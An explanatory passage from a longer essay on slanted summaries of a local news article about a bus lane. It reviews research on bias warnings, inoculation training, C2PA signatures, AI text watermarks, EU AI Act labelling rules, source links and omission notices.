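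The closest existing label for the bus-lane summary is the "missing context" rating that Facebook's fact-checkers have used, since a "Rated false" tag would be inaccurate. A more useful note would list the missing facts: "The article also reports lower takings at eleven shops, longer car journeys and the loss of 60 parking spaces." Readers would then have three points for the lane and three against without opening the article. But whoever writes the note has to choose which omissions matter, and could slant the note too.

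Timing affects how well a warning works. In a 2005 review of thirty years of research on the misinformation effect, Loftus reported that warnings given before a misleading account could help people resist it. Later warnings helped mainly when the wrong detail was still hard to recall. This research concerns memories of events, not opinions about policies, but it is a reason to put a warning above a summary. The warning's content also matters. In Sim and colleagues' road-sign experiment, naming an AI as the author gave no protection.

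Even an early warning may fail. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested slanted wording. Their views moved towards the tool's position, and warning them about its bias before or after the task made no difference. However, this influence may be harder to counter in writing than in reading. The tool influenced people more than its suggestions did when shown as plain text, partly because they had put the slanted views into their own writing.

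Warnings had more effect in an experiment where they named the direction of the slant. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the misconception with ChatGPT, which argued for economists' consensus view.

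| What participants saw before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| A warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with material linking OpenAI's Sam Altman to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

A warning about bias that didn't name its direction weakened persuasion less than either of these. If a warning that named the direction worked equally well on a summary, it would reduce a shift of 0.28 standard deviations to about 0.20.

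The experiment also shows how someone could misuse such warnings, because they weakened a correction of a misconception. An opponent of the bus lane could attach the same kind of warning to a balanced summary. The effect of a directional warning depends on whom the reader distrusts. "A supporter of the lane chose these sentences" might put opponents on their guard, but other supporters could take it as a recommendation.

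*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* reports that warnings shown before biased news articles and annotations in their text both made readers more aware of the bias, while a label with the article's political leaning did not. None of these aids had a general effect on readers' views of the topic, but the articles' slant hadn't significantly changed those views either, so there was little effect for the aids to reverse. Participants also rated articles they agreed with as less biased, which suggests that supporters of the bus lane would see less wrong with the supporter's summary.

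### The implied truth effect

When some items in a feed carry a warning, people may think the items without one are sound. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Someone who scrolls past ten summaries, two of them tagged "missing context", may assume that a checker has approved the other eight. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

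The effect is small. Clayton and colleagues estimated that untagged false headlines gained 0.02 points when other headlines carried a "Disputed" tag and 0.04 when the tag was "Rated false". Neither gain was statistically significant, but both were close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand had found in an earlier study, and Clayton and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

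A small rise in belief in untagged summaries can still outweigh the benefit of tagging if checkers miss most of the slanted ones. Suppose a "missing context" tag lowers belief in a slanted summary by 0.34 points, as the "Rated false" tag did, and belief in each untagged slanted summary rises by 0.03. If checkers tag one slanted summary in five, the 0.34 reduction exceeds the total rise of 0.12 for the other four. If they tag one in twenty, the total rise for the other nineteen is 0.57, and readers are worse off overall. The break-even point is about one in twelve. The rise is probably smaller when tags are very rare, because people who almost never see a tag have little reason to infer anything from its absence.

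Positive labels may solve this problem. In a 2020 study, Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as verified, and the implied truth effect disappeared because readers no longer took a missing tag to mean that a headline had passed a check. A platform could likewise mark summaries that a checker has compared with the article and found balanced.

AI labels could have a similar side effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to an AI, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content. If AI summaries are labeled there, the campaigner's hand-picked sentences may look more trustworthy because they have no label,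 although nobody seems to have tested this with summaries.

### Whether warnings backfire

Jachim and colleagues feared that warnings would make people cling harder to their beliefs. The best-known evidence comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. Later researchers have rarely found this effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired.

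Nyhan also worked on the experiment on fact-check tags. He and his colleagues had expected the tags to work less well on headlines that suited people's politics, but they found no consistent difference. In one comparison, the "Rated false" tag reduced belief in anti-Trump headlines more among Trump's critics than among his supporters, the opposite of what they had expected.

The strongest warning in the ChatGPT experiment made people write more and argue harder, but they still moved towards the economists' view about three quarters as far as people who saw no warning. A note about missing context gives readers even less to resist than a correction does, because a supporter of the bus lane can accept that eleven shops reported lower takings and still want the lane. General distrust is therefore a more realistic worry than backfire.

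### Training readers in advance

Project Censored, an American organisation that promotes media literacy, recommends "frame-checking" in addition to fact-checking. Readers ask whose views a story includes, what it emphasises and what it leaves out. Even without the article, a reader of the bus-lane summary could ask what happened to drivers, shopkeepers and people who live nearby.

The questions can give readers reason to suspect that a summary is misleading, but they can't confirm it. If the trial really had left nobody worse off, an honest summary could use the same three sentences. There also seems to be no controlled trial of frame-checking, so it is unclear whether people who learn it in a classroom keep asking the questions when they scroll through a feed.

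Inoculation trains people by showing them a weakened example of a manipulation technique and explaining how it works, so that they recognise the technique later. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published tests of five short videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. In randomised experiments with more than 6,000 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising these techniques. In a field test on YouTube, they improved recognition by about 5% on average.

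None of the five videos deals with selective omission, and the bus-lane summary uses none of the techniques they cover. Readers who have learned to look for emotional language might even find its calm tone reassuring. A video about omission could show the ten sentences of the article and then the two campaigners' summaries side by side. Omission may be harder to teach, though, because readers can't see a missing sentence in the text the way they can see emotional language.

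The benefits of inoculation also fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who played *Bad News*, an online game in which players practise misinformation techniques, rated misleading headlines as less reliable for at least three months if they were tested regularly. Without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months, so the tests may have served as reminders. A resident who took a similar course in January would probably need a refresher before the council's vote on 12 May.

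Researchers disagree about whether training also makes people distrust accurate material. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games in 2023 and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, and no better at telling true from false. In a 2025 meta-analysis of a wider set of inoculation experiments, Almog Simchon and colleagues found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news and did not become more distrustful in general.

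Neither analysis shows whether training helps readers recognise slanted summaries, because slanted and fair summaries can both contain only true statements. Researchers could test this by showing trained and untrained people the supporter's summary and a balanced one. Training would be useful only if it lowered trust in the supporter's summary more than in the balanced one, since an equal drop would mean it had only made people more suspicious.

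## Records of where a summary came from

A provenance record is data attached to a text, or a mark hidden in it, that shows who or what produced the text. Software can check this record, whereas readers have to take a disclosure label on trust. The main methods for text are signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident note that accompanies a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in an AI model's choice of words. Both are becoming more common because European law now requires the makers of AI tools to mark their output.

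### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it draws on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. It is currently used mostly for pictures, audio and video. Leica built the standard into a consumer camera in 2023, and image generators attach C2PA metadata to their output.

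Suppose the local newspaper signs its bus-lane article. Under the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The newspaper's publishing software lists facts about the article, called assertions, such as its date and whether an AI tool helped to write it.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash.
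3. The software combines the assertions and the hash into a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. A certificate from an outside authority links the key to the newspaper.
4. These parts form a "manifest", which the software embeds in the file or stores elsewhere.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and certificate.

If someone changes "eleven" shops to "one" in sentence 4, the hashes will no longer match and the reader's software will report a problem. But if someone deletes the manifest, the reader sees an ordinary unsigned article and gets no warning. Screenshots and most uploads also strip the manifest, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a manifest as evidence of provenance but draws no conclusion from a missing one.

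The signer is often not the author. When Anthropic's model Claude produces an image file, the company attaches a signed note that Claude made or processed it, but the note doesn't identify the user. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a statement is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that readers still have to decide how far they trust the signer.

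Researchers disagree about how soon people can rely on the C2PA standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in an independent security analysis that the current specifications do not achieve their stated security goals. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Young and colleagues, who work for C2PA co-founder Microsoft, are more hopeful. They think signed metadata can give reliable results if a hidden watermark lets software recover a lost manifest, but their claim is about images, audio and video.

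Text is harder because a plain passage has nowhere to put metadata. Young and colleagues say that signed metadata works only for text in formats such as Office documents and PDFs. But version 2.4 of the standard also allows software to put a manifest in a web page's code, in a comment block or in a string of invisible characters that survives copying and pasting, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. However, a paper in the document register of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international standard for digital characters, argues that the invisible characters break that standard's rules. Other software might therefore remove them.

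### Watermarks in AI-written text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. An AI model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good options, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". A random number normally determines which one it uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the key can check whether the words match the choices that the key would produce.

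Length matters because ordinary text can match the key by luck. In a simplified case, every free choice is between two equally good words, and watermarked text always follows the key. Ordinary text then has a one in two chance of matching the key at each choice. If a passage has only three free choices, ordinary text will match all of them one time in eight, so a perfect match is weak evidence of a watermark. With 20 free choices, the chance is about one in a million.

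Suppose an editor replaces eight of those 20 words. About four of the new words will match by chance, leaving 16 matches out of 20. About one in 170 passages of ordinary text has at least that many matches, so someone checking thousands of summaries would get many false alarms. Real edits remove more matches, because changing a word can also change whether the words after it match the key.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. Factual passages carry a weaker watermark because they allow fewer choices of wording. If someone asks an AI tool to copy sentences 2, 3 and 6 of the bus-lane article, the tool has no choice of wording, so the copy should have almost no watermark to detect. The slant comes from the choice of sentences, which the watermark doesn't record.

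| What someone does with the text | Metadata in the file | Invisible characters | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the original file | Survives | Survive | Survives |
| Copies and pastes the words | Lost | Should survive | Survives |
| Retypes the words exactly | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Posts a screenshot | Lost | Lost | Survives if someone converts the picture back into text |
| Paraphrases | Lost | Lost | Weakened or lost |

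Most summaries are also very short. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires a watermark only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (the units in which models process text), or roughly 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, has explained that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The typical AI summary in Pew's search data was 67 words long and the supporter's bus-lane summary has 33, so both would fall well below the threshold.

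Checking a watermark is difficult for ordinary readers. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can estimate only whether Claude was involved. A negative result doesn't show whether a person or another company's model wrote the text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, although anyone can check the signed metadata in Claude's files. Under the code, companies must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each one.

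### A valid record on a slanted summary

A provenance record shows where a text came from, but not whether a context shift has changed what the source seems to say. The supporter who picks three sentences by hand produces a summary entirely in the newspaper's own words, with no AI mark. If the supporter signed it, the signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the supporter issued those three sentences and that nobody has altered them since.

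Suppose instead that one resident asks Claude for a balanced summary and another asks for the case in favour of the lane. If both summaries are long enough, they will carry the same watermark. The watermark doesn't record the instruction Claude was given, so a detector can't show which summary is slanted.

Marks can also cast doubt on honest work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications staff who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own press releases could leave an AI watermark in them. This is more likely with translation, where Claude chooses every word, than with proofreading, where it changes only a few. Anthropic therefore cautions that a mark doesn't show who wrote the original.

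An opponent could exploit this by asking Claude to reword the council's honest report on the trial, posting the result, and citing the watermark as evidence that an AI invented its contents. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, because it makes authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. They focus mainly on images, audio and video, but the same trick should work with text.

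Provenance records are more useful against false attribution. If someone posts an invented summary under the newspaper's name, readers can check whether the newspaper signed it. If a campaign for the bus lane signed a summary, readers could also infer which way the selection probably leans. Including that detail made warnings more effective in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But a campaigner who wants to pass as neutral has no reason to sign.

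### Summaries signed by the publisher

It would help more if the newspaper wrote or approved a summary of its own article and signed it. Readers would then know that a newspaper with no declared side in the dispute and a reputation to protect had taken responsibility for what the summary included and left out. If the supporter cut the signed summary down to its favourable sentences, the signature would no longer match.

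This works only as well as the newspaper's judgement. Even an accurate headline can mislead, and a newspaper that wants clicks may prefer a dramatic summary to a balanced one. Signing summaries also wouldn't stop the supporter's version from circulating unsigned. Readers would be wary of a missing signature only if most honest summaries were signed.

The publisher could also tie the summary to an exact version of the article. A C2PA manifest can list a work's "ingredients", the earlier works that went into it, and the specification includes steps for checking them. The summary's manifest could include the article's hash. If the newspaper later corrected sentence 4 from eleven shops to fifteen, software would find that the article no longer matched the hash and could warn readers that the summary describes an earlier version. C2PA also supports trusted time-stamps, which would show that the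 summary existed by a certain date.

Binding would identify the exact text for a human or automatic checker to compare with the summary, though it would not itself reveal a slant. It would also expose a line planted in the article after the newspaper signed it, but not one planted earlier, because the hash would cover that line too.

It is unclear whether any publisher signs summaries this way yet. The closest precedent Young and colleagues describe is a Microsoft Research prototype for certifying news reports, videos and transcripts, which later developed into C2PA. Signing would add little work for a newspaper that already has an editor check each summary.

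### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two duties that matter for summaries. "Providers", the companies that make AI systems, must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. "Deployers", the organisations and professionals who use these systems, must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment postponed the marking duty to 2 December for systems already on the market, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed that day that the grace period had expired. The amendment did not postpone the duty to use visible labels. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

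The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Those that don't sign must show that they comply by other, adequate means. The code generally requires at least two layers of marking, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one, because the code treats it as unable to carry metadata. In practice, most AI summaries that people copy into a post will have either a watermark or no marking.

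The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes an example very close to the bus-lane case. In it, an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision needs a label if the newspaper publishes it on its website without human review. The table applies the guidelines to other versions of the case, assuming each AI summary is long enough to need a watermark.

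| Who makes the summary | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter copies three sentences by hand | Not required | Not required |
| A resident asks a chatbot for a summary and reads it privately | Required | Not required |
| A resident posts a chatbot's summary in a personal capacity | Required | Not required |
| A campaign group publishes an AI summary that nobody has reviewed | Required | Required |
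| A newspaper publishes an AI summary after an editor has checked it and the newspaper has accepted responsibility | Required | Not required |

Extractive tools such as the *Out-of-Context Summarizer*, which copy sentences unchanged, are hard to classify. The guidelines list AI-generated summaries among the outputs that need a mark, but exclude output that merely reproduces or arranges existing content. Extractive summaries seem to fit both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

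The exception for human review has two conditions. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including its facts, and a person or organisation must accept legal responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system do the review is not enough. If an AI tool substantially changes the text after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. Publishers must document their review process, but the code does not require them to record each review, so an outsider would struggle to confirm that anyone had read a particular summary.

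The exception encourages careful editing but doesn't require balance. A campaign group could have an AI tool write a one-sided summary, assign a knowledgeable editor to confirm that the buses did run four minutes faster, and accept responsibility for the result. The summary would then apparently need no label. A conscientious editor might ask about the shops, but the two conditions don't require it.

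### Whether readers notice and understand the marks

Readers can't see a watermark, so they learn of it only if they use a detector or a platform displays the result. The law doesn't require hosting platforms to display it. The guidelines encourage them to preserve marks, but a platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. Providers must inform people about a marked text by the time of "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as when someone decides to verify the text and opens the detector. Readers therefore have to take the first step, as they do when opening an article.

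Visible symbols work better when they include words. The EU tested its voluntary icons for AI content with users in several member states before settling on them. Freshfields reports that people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included an explicit word, such as "modified".

Understanding what a record proves is harder. In *Examining the impact of provenance-enabled media on trust and accuracy perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 social media users a simulated feed of pictures and videos with provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive items, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest items. Participants tended to confuse the record's reliability with the content's.

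The same confusion could help the supporter of the bus lane, because readers may take a valid signature on the three-sentence summary as a sign that it describes the article fairly. Researchers could test this by showing the summary to one group with a signature and to another without one, then asking both groups what they think the full article says about the shops.

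## Summaries that show their sources and omissions

A signature or watermark can show who made a summary, but not how the summary relates to the article. A summary could disclose four things to show that relationship, and it can disclose any one of them without the others.

| Disclosure | Example for the bus-lane summary | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage supports each claim | A link from "ran four minutes faster" to sentence 2 | Whether the article supports the claim |
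| What the summary leaves out | "The article also reports four objections" | Whether the selection favours one side |
| What instructions the tool received | "Give the case for the bus lane" | Whether someone asked for a slant |
| Who chose those instructions | "A supporter of the lane" | Which way the slant probably leans |

The last two disclosures would expose a slant that someone had requested. They would have warned the people in Velez and colleagues' experiment, whose chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their views. But latent bias appears even when the instructions are neutral, and a campaigner who picks sentences by hand gives no instructions. Someone who makes a neutral request several times and posts the most favourable summary could also truthfully publish that request. The first two disclosures concern the text itself, so they apply however the summary was made.

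### Linking each claim to a passage

Many AI tools link to whole web pages and leave readers to find the relevant passage. A claim-level link instead connects a phrase in the summary to the matching words in the source. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes an interface called Traceable Texts that uses such links. Other tools print quoted evidence beside the summary or highlight the passage inside the article.

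The tool first has to find the right passage. SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets, does this with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. According to *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), SCILIRE retrieves the three paragraphs that best match an AI-generated answer and bolds the matching words. For the claim that bus passenger numbers rose by 12%, a search like this would probably rank sentence 3 first, because no other sentence in the article mentions passengers.

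Lawyers were early users of such features. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. More trust is an improvement only if the summaries are accurate, so later researchers have also measured how many errors people catch.

### Whether quoted passages help people catch errors

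*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 Americans to check 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrongly placed a Scottish study in Canada. Participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an explanation by an AI model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

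| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People with the retrieved paragraphs worked 28% faster than those with the full article and seem to have caught at least as many wrong answers, though they also rejected more correct ones. People with AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. This was a harsh test of explanations because the AI was told to justify every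 answer, even the wrong ones, although some explanations pointed out the error anyway.

Short passages worked less well when the answer was a list or a summary. For these answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with retrieved paragraphs, but that difference could have been due to chance. The experiment tested only false statements, not omissions.

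Outside an experiment, people have to decide for themselves whether to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users and surveyed another 1,000. The interviewees tended to prefer quoted excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check. One said she probably wouldn't do the extra work if she was in a rush. In the survey, almost 95% said they checked AI answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. Click records suggest that people check much less often than they report.

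### How reliable the links are

Links help only if they lead to the right place. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers.

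The test was deliberately unusual, since few people paste in a quotation and ask a chatbot where it came from. It also ran each query only once, on tools that are now old. It shows that chatbots could confidently give useless citations in early 2025, but not how often links fail in ordinary summaries today.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. An AI model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. Petrova (2026) reported the figure in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

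The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and did not mention 7.0%. At least one page contradicted 2.7% of the claims, and the pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The researchers did not measure skew, and they use "omitted" for the 7.0% of claims missing from the sources, not for source material missing from the summary.

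The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower than 11% because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video pages. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cited such a page were sound, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed before the software could read the cited pages. But a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it, and the typical Overview cited eight. The link next to a claim may therefore lead to a page that doesn't support it, even when another cited page does.

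Choosing better sources would probably not solve this. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found almost no relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims they supported.

Another 2026 test suggests that AI answers can become more accurate while matching their linked sources less often. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the test covered 4,326 Google searches and that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. TechSpot reports that the share of searches with a mismatch between the Overview and its sources rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test used one AI model to grade another and relied on an old, error-filled benchmark that didn't reflect real searches.

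The 56% and 11% figures are compatible because the first counts searches and the second counts claims. An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so a mostly sound answer can still include a bad one. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's data, about 58% of the Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to the other test's 56%, although the two may have defined a mismatch differently.

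A working link can also lead to a false page. TechSpot describes a BBC journalist who published false claims in a blog post and later found Google repeating them. Anyone who followed a link to the post would have found full support for the claims.

### Perfect links on a slanted summary

Suppose the three sentences in the supporter's bus-lane summary link to sentences 2, 3 and 6 of the article, which they match word for word. Faithfulness is 100%, but the skew is still +60 points. The opponent's summary and a balanced one would also pass this check.

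A link can only be attached to something the summary contains, so the supporter's summary can't have one for the shops' lower takings, which it leaves out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions in general, unlike false claims, leave no words to check.

Checking the links could leave readers feeling better informed than they are. At 33 seconds each, checking three claims against quoted passages takes about 100 seconds, while reading a whole 800-word article takes about 200. A reader who checks the links can find that every claim is true without learning of any objections the summary left out.

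How a tool displays its evidence makes some difference. A box that quotes only the matching sentence hides the text around it. If the three links instead open the article, and the reader also sees one sentence on either side of each highlighted passage, they will see sentences 1 to 7, which include three of the four objections. This depends on how the reporter arranged the article. If all the objections had come at the end, the reader would have seen at most one.

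Links may also make a slanted summary seem more credible. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers and appeared to make the AI's response more credible. One of their own interviewees, a 17-year-old, said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research. If the newspaper's name appears beside all three of the supporter's sentences, readers may assume the newspaper would endorse the selection.

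Showing sources probably has only a small effect on readers' trust. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions had source icons, some had a confidence rating and some had neither. Source icons did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with no indicator. Checking a link and finding that it supports the claim might raise trust more than an icon does, but the experiment didn't test this because participants couldn't open the sources.

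Making people more sceptical of AI might not help much either, because even sceptical participants in the experiment with customer reviews underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. Wang and colleagues suggest making people aware of this influence, for instance by showing them afterwards which source had changed their ratings.

### What an omission notice would say

A notice could tell readers about omissions that the source links don't show, such as "This summary leaves out four objections in the article." But every summary omits something, so a count of omissions means little unless it covers both sides of the argument.

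| Summary | Points for the lane left out | Points against left out |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter's (sentences 2, 3 and 6) | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Opponent's (sentences 4, 5 and 7) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Shopkeepers' newsletter (sentences 4 and 7) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Balanced (two for, two against, one neutral) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first and last rows differ clearly, although both summaries leave out objections. The newsletter's row looks almost as lopsided as the opponent's, but readers can already see from its heading that it covers only the effects on shops. A notice can show that a selection is uneven, but readers still have to judge whether there was a good reason for it.

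A count doesn't tell readers what the objections are, whereas a "missing context" note lists the missing facts. But listing all four objections takes 35 words, more than the supporter's entire 33-word summary. One solution is a single line that opens into a list, with each objection linked to its sentence in the article. In Prajod and colleagues' study, most people who preferred a one-line disclosure about AI use also wanted a way to see more detail. Many readers won't open the list, so the line should at least mention that the objections concern shops, car journeys, parking and side streets.

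Listing what a summary leaves out is much harder for long documents. When Lee and colleagues had an AI model condense company filings to about 4% of their length, a complete list of omissions would have reproduced most of the other 96%. A notice for a filing therefore has to list only the important omissions, which makes it a second summary that can be slanted in the same ways as the first.

### Prototypes for lawyers and doctors

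The closest existing tool to an omission notice is Farzi and colleagues' prototype for legal depositions, the written records of sworn testimony given before a trial. An AI model extracts the key facts from the transcript and records the page and line where each one appears. The prototype then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer sees a list of the missing and partly present facts, can click through to the testimony, and decides which to add.

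The prototype also distinguishes several ways a citation can fail. In one example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited passage gives the amount without mentioning life insurance. The tool marks the citation as accurate but insufficient. Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the system on nine depositions but report no trial with lawyers, so it is unknown whether the list improves summaries or saves time.

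Doctors have a strong reason to worry about omissions in summaries. In one evaluation of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts, clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites that evaluation and presents a tool that lists likely omissions in summaries of hospital stays.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. Their tool takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from a new patient's notes, and an AI model checks which of them the summary doesn't cover. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

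Two doctors then reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when an AI model judged importance instead. That is a useful improvement, but neither doctor confirmed the other 4.4, and a reader who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the list.

In Karkehabadi and colleagues' method, someone first names the fact to look for. The software then changes that fact in the source and measures how much the change lowers the probability an AI model assigns to the unchanged summary. If it changed the bus-lane article to say that thirty shops had lost takings instead of eleven, the probability of the supporter's summary should stay about the same, because the summary never mentions shops. The method gave the incomplete summary the higher omission score in about 76–83% of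 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers allowed for the effect of rewording the source, the figure fell to 59–62%.

None of these tools would transfer easily to the bus-lane article. Doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and have written hospital summaries for decades, while residents disagree about whether parking matters more than bus times. A model trained on a newspaper's past summaries would learn what its editors considered important, including any slant they had. No published trial seems to have tested omission notices with ordinary news readers, so it is unclear whether a notice would change their opinions or only make them trust the summary less.

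### Who would attach the notice

An AI company could build the notice into its summarising tool. The tool already has the article, and a notice would help most when the slant is unintentional. But a tool that neglects the middle of an article when summarising it may neglect the same part when listing the omissions. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* mentions the design principle that an AI model should not audit its own work, which addresses this problem.

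The newspaper could publish a short list of its article's main points, including the four objections. Any tool could then compare a summary with that list. This would remove the need to guess what matters, but it would give the editors more influence over every summary of their work.

The supporter of the bus lane has no reason to attach a notice that undoes the effect of the summary. Someone who copies three sentences by hand can leave the notice off, and someone who uses an AI tool can delete it or crop it out of a screenshot. The supporter could even write a notice that is true but misleading, such as "Not included: the date of the vote, the length of the lane and the regional funding." It would look candid and mention another point in the lane's favour, but still leave out all four objections.

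A notice can work against someone who deliberately distorts an article only if someone else adds it. A social media platform could add one when a post links to the article, but without a link its software has nothing to compare the post with. The platform would also have to judge which points count as objections in thousands of local disputes it knows little about.

### When a few readers check for everyone

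Links may still protect people who never click them, because one careful reader can find the missing objections and tell the others. Suppose 1,000 people see the supporter's post, and after the first 100 views someone follows a link, reads on and lists the objections in a reply. If half of the remaining 900 read the reply, 450 people learn what the summary left out. At the click rate Pew found for links inside AI summaries, only about ten of the 1,000 would have opened the article themselves.

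Fact-checkers already publish investigations of false statements. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes AI Overviews that repeated claims about miscaptioned videos which the British fact-checking organisation had already debunked. Google replied that it uses such examples to improve its features, so a published investigation can help people who never read it.

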